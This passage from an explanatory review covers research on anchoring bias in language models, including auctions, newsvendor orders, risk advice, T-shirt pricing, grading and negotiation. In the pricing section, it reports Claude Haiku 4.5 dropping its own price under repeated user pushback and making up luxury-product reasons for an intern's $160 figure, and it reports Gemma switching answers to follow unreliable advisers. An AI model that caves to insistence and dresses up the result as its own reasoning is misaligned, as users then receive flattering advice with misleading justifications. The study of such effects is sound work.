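| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

Larger models generally moved less than small ones, and the two that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, had the lowest overall shares. GPT-4o's results matter most here because Yin's bidders ran on that model. Its two-step index of 0.34 is below the human average of 0.49, and the slot machine noticeably changed its answers to only about one question in eight. GPT-4o evidently doesn't copy every number it reads, which weakens the crudest explanation of Yin's bids, though a model could ignore a slot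 machine and still copy a figure from an auctioneer.

These shares may overstate anchoring, because neither measure accounts for direction. Huang and colleagues use the absolute value of the index, so moving away from the anchors counts the same as moving towards them. The slot-machine measure also picks up random variation, because models choose their words partly at random. A model that estimates a pelican's weight at 5 kg half the time and 8 kg the other half would show an average difference of 24% between pairs of answers even without a slot machine. The significance test should exclude most such cases, but it doesn't exclude questions where the sentence pushed the answer the wrong way.

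### Confidence protects a model, even when it is wrong

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tried to predict when a model's answer will move. They put the slot-machine sentence before 50 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset. They gave each question nine candidate answers and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each, rather than having the model write its own answer. For Gandhi's age at death, the candidates ran from 64 to 79, and the slot machine stopped on either 64 or 79.

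They defined a model's certainty as the highest probability it gave to any candidate without the slot machine sentence, and its accuracy as how close its average answer was to the truth. They measured how much probability moved between candidates when they added the sentence. For example, if 77 falls from 50% to 40% and 79 rises from 10% to 20%, the shift is 0.10.

Across six Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answers given with greater certainty shifted less, by about 0.04 for each standard deviation of certainty. Accuracy made no detectable difference after controlling for certainty, so the slot machine shifted confident wrong answers about as little as confident right ones. Something similar seems to hold for people, since those who feel they know a topic anchor less, and they can feel that way and still be wrong.

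Simple arithmetic could produce much of this pattern. Suppose the slot machine triples the odds a model gives to one answer. If the model had given that answer a probability of 50%, the probability rises to 75%, a gain of 25 points. If the model was confident in another answer and had given this one only 5%, the probability rises to 14%, a gain of 9 points. A confident model's small shift therefore doesn't show that the model filters out irrelevant numbers, and it might shift just as little in response to a useful number.

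Certainty predicted anchoring better in models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a program for continuing text into an assistant. In base models, which have not had this training, the link was present within each model but almost disappeared when Owusu and Feldman pooled them. The same level of certainty apparently corresponded to different amounts of anchoring in the Llama and Qwen base models.

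High anchors also had more influence than low ones. Base models moved toward the anchor on at least 92% of questions, whether it was high or low. Instruction-tuned models did so on 78% to 86% of questions after a high anchor, but only 50% to 64% after a low one. Chance would give 50%. For these models, a low anchor often changed the answer without moving it toward the anchor, and a measure that ignores direction would count many of those changes as anchoring.

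### A shoplifter and two dice

Low confidence does not always lead to a large effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns choices, scores and probabilities instead of text. The test adapted an experiment by Englich and colleagues (2006), in which people threw two dice before sentencing an offender. Jev read that two dice had landed on a given sum, then judged a shoplifting case on a scale from 3 to 9 months. It gave 500 responses for each sum from 2 to 12.

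Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months after a sum of 3 and 6.55 months after a sum of 9, a difference of 0.30 months, or about nine days. In the human experiment, the averages after the same two sums were 5.28 and 7.81 months, a difference of more than ten weeks. Dividing each difference by the six points between the sums gives an anchoring index of 0.05 for Jev and 0.42 for the people.

With so many responses, chance can't explain Jev's shift. But the sentences fell slightly as the dice sum went from 2 to 4 and generally rose from 5 onwards.

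Jev's average confidence in its judgement also never exceeded 17.6% on a scale from 0 to 100%, so Owusu and Feldman's results would suggest that it was easy to sway. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they measure confidence differently and Jev's answers could move by only six months. The people in the original experiment also threw the dice themselves, which may have drawn more attention to the number than a sentence in a prompt does.

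### Tracing the number through the model

Other researchers have looked for the anchor's influence inside models. This requires access to a model's internal values, so they use small models whose developers publish them.

The least invasive method measures how much each part of the prompt contributes to the answer. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) wrote prompts modelled on the wheel-of-fortune experiment, divided them into four parts, including the anchor, and tested all 16 combinations. For each answer from 0% to 100%, Valencia-Clavijo then averaged how much adding the anchor changed the log-probability. This average is called a Shapley value, a term from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among its members.

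High anchors raised the average answer in most of the tests on six models. On the question about African countries from the original anchoring experiment, Llama-2-7B's average answer was 63 points higher with the high anchor than with the low one, although the anchors were only 55 points apart. Valencia-Clavijo suspected that the experiment was in the model's training data and left that question out of the overall scores.

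The Shapley values were less consistent. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor usually raised the answers but contributed less than the low anchor did. These results are compatible because the comparison averages over all 101 possible answers. It measures how much the anchor changed their probabilities overall, and can miss whether the anchor favoured the answers closest to it.

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, and activation patching tests which words affect the answer at which layers. Researchers disrupt the model's internal processing, restore the original values for one word at one layer, and measure how far the original answer returns. Huang and colleagues did this for ten questions on which Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, had anchored. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the earlier layers, and not clearly more than the words naming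 what the question was about. They therefore describe anchoring as shallow.

They also searched the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers, and found that the model mentioned the anchor more often on questions where it anchored. They suggest that other considerations dilute the anchor's influence as the model reasons. A strong anchoring effect could also cause the model to write about the anchor.

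*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) is the most detailed study. It turned 100 questions into multiple-choice problems with nine options and replaced the slot machine's number with a row of Xs for comparison. In all four models tested, the number made the matching option more competitive with the correct one. The published average shifts give an anchoring index of roughly 0.08 for the two Llama models, 0.25 for the Qwen base model and 0.34 for its instruction-tuned version. These figures assume that the two anchors mark the ends of the range of options, as they do in the published example.

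Owusu and colleagues then ranked the connections between the model's components by how much they contributed to this change. To check the ranking, they kept the top connections as they were without the number and left everything else as it was with the number present. The top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the difference that a low anchor had made in the Qwen base model, but only 41% in the instruction-tuned Llama, so the effect is more spread out in some models than in others. Ranking whole components instead of connections worked much worse, which suggests that no isolated "anchoring component" is responsible.

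Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top connections within each model. Post-training had a larger effect on which connections mattered. When the researchers applied the ranking from the instruction-tuned Qwen to the base version, the top 5% recovered 29% of the low anchor's effect instead of 92%. The important connections started in the earlier layers of Llama and in the middle and later layers of Qwen. Huang and colleagues patched only a Llama model, so their conclusion that anchoring happens early may not apply to other models.

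None of this work compared an irrelevant number with an informative one. If both acted through the same connections, that would suggest that the model tends to favour any number in the prompt, and Yin's bidders might have been copying the disclosed average. If they acted through different connections, the model would presumably be distinguishing between them. Outside researchers can't run the comparison on GPT-4o because OpenAI has not published the model's weights.

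### Known facts and invented quantities

Yin's bidders are most like a model that has no idea of the answer. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) compared that situation with one in which the model has some idea of the answer. Bose introduced PsyAgentBench, a collection of classic psychology experiments rewritten for language models, and ran its anchoring test on gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI has published. Some questions were about general knowledge, and others were about commodities that Bose had invented, so that the model could not have learned the answers.

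Bose also tested whether the prompt's wording changed the result. Half of the prompts announced a study of anchoring bias, while the others presented a routine estimation task. Some prompts also described the model as warm and cooperative, or as sceptical and independent-minded. Each combination produced 150 to 160 answers.

On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was exactly 0 in all six combinations. On invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 0.96 in the routine version and between 0.98 and 1.01 when the prompt announced the study. The model therefore gave its own answer if it had one and otherwise returned the anchor almost unchanged. Warning the model that the study was about anchoring or giving it a sceptical personality made little difference.

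The announcement helps rule out the possibility that language models, which have read about famous experiments, may simply act out the expected result. In Bose's version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B never followed a unanimous wrong majority until the prompt named the experiment, and then did so 83% of the time. If it had been acting out anchoring in the same way, naming the study should have made it anchor on known facts too.

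Bose at first called the response to invented quantities mechanical, but now gives equal weight to another reading. When the anchor is the only information in the prompt, using it as the estimate is "arguably the rational use of the sole available signal". A standard formula for combining two estimates shows when that reading holds. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the second one deserves this weight:

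weight = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *c*²)

Here *s* is the typical error of the model's own estimate, and *c* is the typical error of the number as a guide to the answer. The number should get no weight when *s* is 0, meaning the model's estimate is exactly right, and nearly full weight when *s* is very large, meaning the estimate is a guess. Both of Bose's results fit the formula, as long as the number is some guide to the answer. A slot machine's number is no guide, which amounts to an infinitely large *c*, so it should get no weight however large *s* is.

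There was less reason to adopt the number here than there was for Yin's bidders to adopt the tier average, because that average included each bidder's own valuation. With an invented commodity, the number is informative only if whoever wrote the question chose one near the truth, which is plausible in conversation but was false in this experiment.

Even so, a model that uses the only number available would bid the tier average, as GPT-4o often did. Bose's results make Yin's unsurprising, but they don't show whether such a model would also adopt a number it had been told was random.

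According to Bose, people behave differently from gpt-oss-120B at both extremes because they typically know something about the answer and move part of the way toward the anchor. By the formula, an index of about a half would be right for someone who trusted the anchor as much as their own guess. Bose could not test whether the model has a similar middle range, because that requires questions whose answers it partly knows.

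Other models may well shift partway toward an anchor. The small models that Owusu and colleagues studied did so on average. The index of 0.34 for GPT-4o on SynAnchors also looks like a partial shift, but it is an average. GPT-4o could have moved about a third of the way on every question, or copied the anchor on about a third of the questions and ignored it on the rest.

A median index of 0 can also mislead, because a minority of answers may still have moved. In 3% to 4% of answers about the invented quantities, the model rejected a tiny anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher. It evidently had some estimate of a plausible quantity, even for things that don't exist.

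### The same number from two sources

A researcher can test whether a number's source affects a model's answer by keeping the number and changing the source. Jhang (2026) did this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, using 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The design follows others that separate relevant from irrelevant anchors, including AnchorBench by Borjigin and colleagues (2026).

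Each question had a high anchor, 1.5 times the true value, and a low anchor, the true value divided by 1.5. The same anchors came from an unrelated random-number generator in one condition and from a "reliable reference source" in the other. The models also answered without any anchor.

Jhang calculated the anchoring index from logarithms, so that the size of the quantity would not matter:

index = ln(answer after high anchor ÷ answer after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

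If the true value is 1,200, the anchors are 800 and 1,800. A model that answers 1,000 after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one has an index of 0.5.

Jhang also asked for answers in two formats. The model gave either a single estimate or five estimates with weights that added up to 1, and the program took the weighted average of the five. The table shows the average index for each model, with 95% confidence intervals for the single estimates. Jhang ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings.

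| Model | Random number, one estimate | Reliable source, one estimate | Random number, five estimates | Reliable source, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | −0.03 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 0.08 | 0.24 |
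| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not move towards the random number, but they moved nearly halfway towards the same number when it came from a reliable source. A program that copied any figure it was shown would have had an index of 1 in both conditions. People show a weaker version of this pattern. Visibly random numbers had almost no effect on what they would pay, while numbers that might have been informative had a sizeable effect.

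The results for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are too imprecise to interpret. With only 50 questions, a few extreme answers can distort the average. If a model answers in thousands after one anchor and in single units after the other, that question has an index of about plus or minus 8.5 and moves the average by 0.17. Such slips would not have distorted Bose's median, which may be why gpt-oss-120b produced such tidy results there.

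Asking for five estimates did not reliably reduce the pull of random numbers. Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20, but both changes could easily be due to chance.

Most of these comparisons are descriptive. Jhang planned formal tests of anchoring but dropped them for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings because too many of their estimates counted as known answers. In a trial with ten other questions, 80% of GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates without an anchor and 70% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's counted as known answers. The formal test for Claude Sonnet 5.5 found no significant anchoring on random numbers.

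Being able to answer the questions could explain why these models ignored the random number, as it did for gpt-oss-120B on Bose's general-knowledge questions, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. If GPT-6.1 Sol could also answer 80% of the questions in the main experiment, and copied the random number on the rest, its index would have been about 0.20, well above the upper limit of 0.09 in the table. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives 0.30, against an upper limit of 0.10. Both models therefore seem to have resisted random numbers even on questions they could not answer, though the estimates of how many they could answer rest on only ten questions.

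With the reliable source, Jhang found an index of 0.43 for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the model had fully adopted the source's number on the 20% of questions it could not answer, that would account for only 0.20. The rest would have to come from questions it could have answered correctly without help, on which it moved towards a figure that was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

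## Informative numbers that should not simply be copied

The correct weight is zero for a random number and full for the tier average in Yin's auction. For most numbers that people show to a language model, it is somewhere in between. A sales forecast, a colleague's suggestion and an earlier score all carry some information, but the right answer is usually a different number. When it is, a model that copies the number it was shown will answer differently from one that reasons correctly, whereas in Yin's auction both would have given the same answer.

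### The newsvendor problem

A newsvendor decides each morning how many papers to buy without knowing how many people will want one. Any left over in the evening are worthless. Economists use this problem to study decisions under uncertainty because it has an exact answer, which is usually not the average demand.

*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tests language models on a version of the newsvendor problem in which each unit costs 3 francs and sells for 12. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300, so it averages about 150.

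Suppose the seller plans to order *q* units and considers adding one more. If demand is above *q*, the extra unit sells and earns 12 − 3 = 9 francs. Otherwise nobody buys it and the seller loses 3 francs. Adding the unit pays as long as:

9 × (chance that demand is above *q*) > 3 × (chance that it is not)

The two sides are equal when demand is above *q* 25% of the time, which happens at 225. For any price *p* and unit cost *c*, the best order is the *q* that satisfies:

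chance that demand is at most *q* = (*p* − *c*) ÷ *p*

If each unit costs 9 francs, the right-hand side is 3/12, or 0.25, and the best order falls to 75.

The average demand is useful because the best order would rise by 900 if the whole range of demand moved up by 900. But the seller should order 75 more than the average when the margin is high and 75 fewer when it is low, because a missed sale and a leftover unit cost different amounts. At the high margin, ordering the average of 150 earns about 900 francs a round, compared with 1,012 for the best order. At the low margin, it earns nothing on average, compared with 112 for the best order.

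### What the models ordered

Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's small LLaMA-8B, running each condition ten times. Each run lasted 15 rounds, and after each round the model was told the demand and its profit. The table shows the models' average orders alongside those of people in Schweitzer and Cachon's 2000 experiment.

| Buyer | High margin (best order 225) | Low margin (best order 75) |
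|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

At the high margin, GPT-4o ordered almost exactly what people did. Both orders were about a third of the way from the average to the best order, as they would be if GPT-4o and people started at the average and adjusted too little.

That explanation fails for the models at the low margin. A seller who starts at 150 and moves too little towards 75 ends up between the two, as the people did, but all three models ordered more than 150. Someone who always ordered 175, as GPT-4 did on average, would lose about 88 francs a round. Tripling the cost should have reduced the order by 150 units, but GPT-4 reduced it by only 7.

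The human benchmark of 134 may understate how much people overordered, because it seems to describe only one of two groups. Liu and colleagues also published adjustment scores separately for people who started with the high margin and those who started with the low one. These scores imply that, at the low margin, the first group ordered about 134 and the second about 170. Liu and colleagues calculate that GPT-4 overordered by 70% more than people did, but the difference would be about 30% if the two groups were averaged.

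The main exception came with a lognormal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are very large. The best orders were 165 at the high margin and 135 at the low margin, and GPT-4o averaged 166 and 139. GPT-4 averaged 168 and 164, so its good result at the high margin was probably a coincidence. Across all the distributions Liu and colleagues tried, GPT-4's average orders stayed between 163 and 183, while the best order ranged from 75 to 225.

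GPT-4o could also solve the problem when given the formula. Liu and colleagues supplied it and moved demand to between 901 and 1,200, where any order in the range makes a profit. GPT-4o's orders at the two margins averaged 1,126 and 976, and the best orders were 1,125 and 975. LLaMA-8B ordered about 1,000 at both margins. Liu and colleagues conclude that the biases come from the models' architecture and persist even with the formula. That conclusion fits LLaMA-8B's results, but GPT-4o apparently just hadn't worked out the formula for itself.

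The prompt for evenly spread demand gave only the range, so a model that ordered about 150 had calculated the average and made little or no adjustment. The prompt for bell-shaped demand stated the average, and GPT-4o ordered 170 when the best order was 184. That order was more than half of the way from the average to the best order, so stating the average did not obviously keep the model closer to it.

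Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested five models on the same problem for 20 rounds. They measured anchoring with a factor α:

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

An α of 0 means the model placed the best order, and an α of 1 means it ordered the average. At a high margin, GPT-4o scored 1 and 0.925 with two versions of the prompt, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.405. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, meaning it ordered less than the average when it should have ordered more, so a pull towards the average can't be the whole explanation. A prompt that encouraged slower reflection cut Qwen-2.5-72B's score from 0.70 to 0.255.

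The two studies had different results on how models use another number, the previous round's demand. This number should not affect the order, because the model knows the distribution and each round's demand is independent. Liu and colleagues found that when demand was evenly spread, GPT-4o moved its order towards the last demand after 83% to 100% of its largest errors, far more often than people did. Zhao and colleagues correlated orders with the previous demand and found less of this behaviour in models than in people.

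The measure that Liu and colleagues used may exaggerate how much models move their orders towards the last demand. If a model's orders vary at random around 170, an order of 200 is more likely than usual to exceed demand, and the next order will probably be lower. That drop counts as a move towards the last demand even if the model ignored that demand.

All of these models are old, and the newsvendor results may not hold for the models that companies sell now. But Yin's bidders also ran on GPT-4o, which bid correctly in the auction and ordered incorrectly in the newsvendor problem. A model that tends to settle on an average would do both. This makes it somewhat less likely that GPT-4o bid the tier average because it understood why the average was correct.

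### An answer that deserves a third of the weight

A similar test of newer models uses financial advice. Advisers ask clients how much risk they are willing to take, but clients don't answer consistently. In a US survey that interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009, 41% chose a different answer the second time, and the correlation between the two years' answers was only 0.47.

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 800 of these households and asked what share of each household's savings should be in stocks. Each model received every profile twice, once with each year's answer, with all other facts unchanged. When the answer differed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

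Some movement is right, because the answer says something about the client. To work out how much, Bakshi and colleagues treat each answer as the client's true attitude plus random error. An adviser can predict part of the answer from facts such as age and wealth, and should then move from that prediction towards the stated answer by this share:

λ = (*ρ* − *R*²) ÷ (1 − *R*²)

Here *ρ*, the correlation between repeated answers, is 0.47, and *R*², the share of the variation in answers that the facts explain, is 0.21. λ is therefore 0.33, so when the answer changes by one level, the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude should change by a third of a level.

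The models did not discount the answer this way unless told to. Five of them responded to it almost exactly as strongly as when the prompt described such answers as very reliable. The two Claude models responded 77% and 89% as strongly.

Most models relied on the number much less when the prompt included a warning that about 4 in 10 people change their answer. Four models' responses to the number fell to between 37% and 46% of their former strength, and those of GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell to between 64% and 71%. GPT-6.1 Sol's response fell only to 91%.

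As a side effect, the warning raised the recommended stock holding for clients who refused all financial risk from 4% to 22% of their savings. A client who really does refuse risk would have good reason to object to this advice. The models moved everyone towards a middling portfolio, whereas the formula would have moved each client towards the portfolio predicted from their own circumstances.

Asking the client worked better. In a scripted test, Bakshi and colleagues changed each client's answer by one level, which moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. The advice moved by only 1.9 points if the adviser first asked about the change and the client said it was a mistake. If the client confirmed the change, the advice still reflected it.

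The weight of one third assumes that attitudes stayed the same between interviews, but the 2008 financial crisis came between them and may have changed some households' minds. The comparison also assumes that a model's response to an answer described as very reliable reflects that model's standard for how attitude should affect advice. If the correlation for a stable attitude were 0.8, higher than any Bakshi and colleagues know of for a single question, Claude Sonnet 5.5's response would have been about right, but the other six models would still have overreacted.

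### A suggested price for a T-shirt

How much weight a number deserves may also depend on who supplied it. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) collected more than 350,000 price recommendations from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model played a senior pricing strategist and set the launch price of an organic cotton T-shirt.

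The brief gave a cost of $12 per shirt and a target margin of 50% to 60% or more. It listed three groups of competitors, selling at $10 to $35, $40 to $95 and $100 to $180, and placed the shirt in the middle group. Without a suggested price, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT recommended $56.97.

In the other conditions, the prompt mentioned a suggested price and attributed it to an intern, a colleague, the user's manager, a consulting firm, McKinsey, an unnamed earlier analysis or another language model. The suggested prices ran from $10 to $1,000, and each model gave 300 recommendations for each combination of price and source.

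The table averages the results over the seven sources. The weights treat the model's average price without a suggestion as its first estimate.

| Suggestion to Claude | Average shift | Weight | Suggestion to GPT | Average shift | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | 0.02 | $10 | −$5.26 | 0.11 |
| $30 | −$4.35 | 0.13 | $26 | −$8.30 | 0.27 |
| $52 | −$5.38 | 0.46 | $47 | −$4.51 | 0.45 |
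| $78 | +$6.41 | 0.45 | $70 | +$11.42 | 0.88 |
| $100 | +$5.40 | 0.15 | $90 | +$17.76 | 0.54 |
| $160 | +$5.20 | 0.05 | $160 | +$12.74 | 0.12 |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | 0.00 | $1,000 | +$5.55 | 0.01 |

Both models gave less weight to suggested prices that made less sense, so neither was simply copying. GPT was more easily influenced, and even a suggestion of $1,000 raised its price by more than $5.

We can't tell from these figures how much of the shift was a mistake, because a new T-shirt has no known correct price. A weight of 0.45 would be reasonable if the source judged prices about as well as the model did. The $1,000 suggestion is a clearer case because it gives no useful information about what a mid-range T-shirt should cost, so GPT's small shift looks like anchoring in the narrow sense.

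Claude gave more weight to more credible sources. A suggestion of $52 lowered its price by $2.66 if it came from an intern and by $7.92 if it came from McKinsey. GPT raised its price by about $11 when anyone, even the intern, suggested $70. But the intern's suggestion of $47 barely changed its price, while the same suggestion from McKinsey lowered it by $7.60.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef also suggested the price that each model typically chose on its own, $65 for Claude and $58 for GPT. Claude recommended exactly $65 in 33% of answers without a suggestion, in 68% when McKinsey suggested it and in 24% when an intern did. When an intern suggested $58 to GPT, its average price rose from $56.97 to $63.04, although a pull towards $58 could have raised the average by only about a dollar.

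Cohen and Hage-Youssef made the brief vaguer by replacing the costs with ranges in one version and leaving out the target margin and advertising costs in another. The average shifts changed by no more than about $2, even though an adviser who knows less should rely more on other people's suggestions. The models' own prices hardly changed either, perhaps because the competitors' prices mattered most and were still in the brief.

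These results come from one product and two small models, both of which now have newer versions. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried Gemini 3 Flash but dropped it because its answers were unstable. It showed little or no consistent reaction to the suggestions, so the published results leave out the model that was apparently hardest to influence.

### One follow-up question

In another part of the experiment, the model first gave its own price. The user then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?", and added that somebody had suggested a different one. If the model did not adopt that price exactly, the user repeated the suggestion up to four more times. The table shows how often the models adopted the suggested price.

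| Suggestion (Claude / GPT) | Claude, first follow-up | Claude, up to five | GPT, first follow-up | GPT, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | 84% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| $52 / $47 | 100% | 100% | 26% | 69% |
| $65 / $58 | 100% | 100% | 66% | 93% |
| $78 / $70 | 98% | 100% | 32% | 68% |
| $100 / $90 | 64% | 99% | 1% | 11% |
| $160 / $160 | 13% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
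| $1,000 / $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude adopted $78 exactly in only 15% of answers when the suggestion came first, but in 98% after a single follow-up. It rarely chose a price in between. When the suggested price was $100 or $160, it either took the new price or stayed within $2 of its old one.

Claude also changed its reasons along with its price. In one exchange it recommended $48 as a competitive launch price for the middle group. When the user replied that an intern had suggested $160, Claude changed its answer to $160 and explained that the cotton, certification and guarantee made the shirt a luxury product. Nothing in the second answer showed that the price came from an intern.

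Claude resisted the $10 price far more than the $160 price, which looks sensible. The company loses money on every shirt at $10, whereas $160 falls inside the luxury range in the brief. That makes $160 easier to defend, although Cohen and Hage-Youssef describe the two prices as equally indefensible and find the difference in Claude's resistance notable.

The abstract attributes these reversals to the challenge "Are you sure?", but every follow-up also named the price and its source. The first follow-up introduced them with "In fact", which a model could read as a correction. The experiment shows what happens when a user questions an answer and supplies another, but it cannot separate the effect of the question from the effect of the number.

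### Anchoring or deference

Anchoring is the effect of the number itself, whoever mentions it. A model can also move its answer towards a number out of deference, because of who is speaking or because they insist. Researchers call deference to the user sycophancy. Moving may also be justified, if the speaker probably has information the model lacks.

Deference can't explain the newsvendor results, because nobody recommended an order. The T-shirt experiment can separate the effect of the number from the effect of its source, because different sources suggested the same price. Claude's price fell by $2.66 when an intern suggested $52, and by another $5.26 when McKinsey did. The number can't have caused the additional drop, because it was the same in both cases. Anchoring could therefore have contributed roughly $2.66 at most, and part of that may reflect some trust in interns.

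Deference is harder to separate from sound inference, since a consulting firm may well know more about pricing. A manager has authority over the user but no stated expertise in pricing, while the consulting firm is there for its expertise. GPT lowered its price by $6.71 when the manager suggested $47 and by $3.33 when the consulting firm did. It may have deferred to rank, although a manager could also know the business better. Claude changed its price slightly more for the consulting firm than for the manager.

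The repeated follow-ups give clearer evidence of deference. They contained the same price from the same source and no new argument, yet the share of conversations in which Claude adopted $160 rose from 13% to 83%. Anchoring might grow with repetition, but a sensible adviser would not keep updating on a fact it had already heard.

Disagreement can also sway a model when there is no new number to copy. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told the model which of the two a fictitious adviser, presented as another language model, had chosen and how often that adviser was right.

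Probability theory shows how far a model should adjust to an adviser's answer. Suppose a model choosing between two answers is 80% confident in one, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks the other. The odds in favour of the model's answer fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7. The model should therefore keep its answer but lower its confidence to 63%.

Google's Gemma 3 12B overreacted to such disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence by 2.58 times the correct amount on average. In the example above, a shift that large would lower its confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice moved its confidence by 1.095 times the correct amount.

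Gemma even followed advisers that picked the right one of two answers only half the time, which is no better than chance. When such an adviser disagreed, Gemma usually changed its answer if its initial confidence had been below about 77%. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since Gemma also changed some answers when it received no advice.

Gemma switched after opposing advice 39% of the time when it could see its own earlier answer and 85% of the time when that answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4o. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up its price almost every time even though the price was still visible in the conversation, so a visible earlier answer does not reliably stop a model from switching. But Claude was responding to a user's challenge, and a price is easier to revise than a latitude because it has no single correct value.

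People usually give advice too little weight, whereas the language models gave it too much. On this evidence, language models would be poor substitutes for people in experiments where someone contradicts the participant.

Yin's auctioneer gave the tier average once, before the bidder had made an estimate, and never questioned a bid. The closest equivalent in the pricing experiment is therefore the part where the suggestion came first. In that part, both models weighed the number instead of simply adopting it. The auctioneer was also the only source of the average in Yin's experiment, so we can't tell from the bids whether GPT-4o would have followed the same number from someone less authoritative.

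### Earlier scores and opening offers

Companies use language models to grade text, and the prompt sometimes includes an earlier draft's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark, but the prompt did not reveal this.

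Seven of the eight models gave lower grades in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades fell by an average of 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41 and Llama-3.3-70B's by 0.03. The score may not have caused the whole drop, because the prompt without it also lacked the attempt number. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that their comparison does not isolate the score's effect.

Comparing high and low earlier scores is more informative because the rest of the prompt stays the same. On one summary, GPT-4.1's grade rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score, an anchoring index of 0.27. A warning to ignore the earlier score reduced the index to about zero, but the grades were still 0.46 points lower than with the same warning and no earlier score. On one piece of creative writing, earlier scores between 1.0 and 3.9 all had nearly the same effect.

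Much of the drop therefore seems to come from learning that the text had failed before, whatever its exact score. A reader could reasonably expect less of a revised text that had just failed, but a grader is supposed to judge the text itself.

Seeing an earlier label can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 222 business messages that another model had classified wrongly. It corrected 22% of them when it saw no earlier label and 11% when it saw the wrong one. They did not vary who had supplied the scores or labels, so anchoring and trust in an earlier judge could both have contributed.

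In a negotiation, the other side has a reason to give a misleading number. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had models bargain in pairs over 161 second-hand products. In one condition, the seller was told to open above its target price, but not by how much.

Judging by the published averages, the instruction raised the final price by about 26% of the gap between the buyer's and the seller's target prices when GPT-4o played both sides. If the buyer hoped to pay $100 and the seller hoped for $200, the buyer would pay about $26 more. The increase was between 29% and 44% of the gap for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

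Telling the buyer about the seller's tactic removed about a sixth of the increase for GPT-4o and about half for Qwen2.5. Takenami and colleagues also report that models trained to reason at length were less affected.

The high opening price may not have caused the whole increase. A seller instructed to start high may also concede more slowly, and the buyer would then pay more even if the first number did not influence it. An opening offer also gives the buyer some information about what the seller will accept. To isolate anchoring, researchers would have to vary the first offer while a fixed program handled the rest of the seller's bargaining.

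## Other auctions with language-model bidders, and a test that would decide

Yin's bidders either knew their valuations exactly or knew only what the seller told them. Most buyers have a rough idea of their valuation and also get a figure from the seller. No published experiment appears to have given language-model bidders both a rough idea of their valuation and a disclosed average. The closest experiments are common-value auctions, in which all the bidders have noisy estimates of the same value, like the oil companies with their surveys.

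### When everyone is guessing the same value

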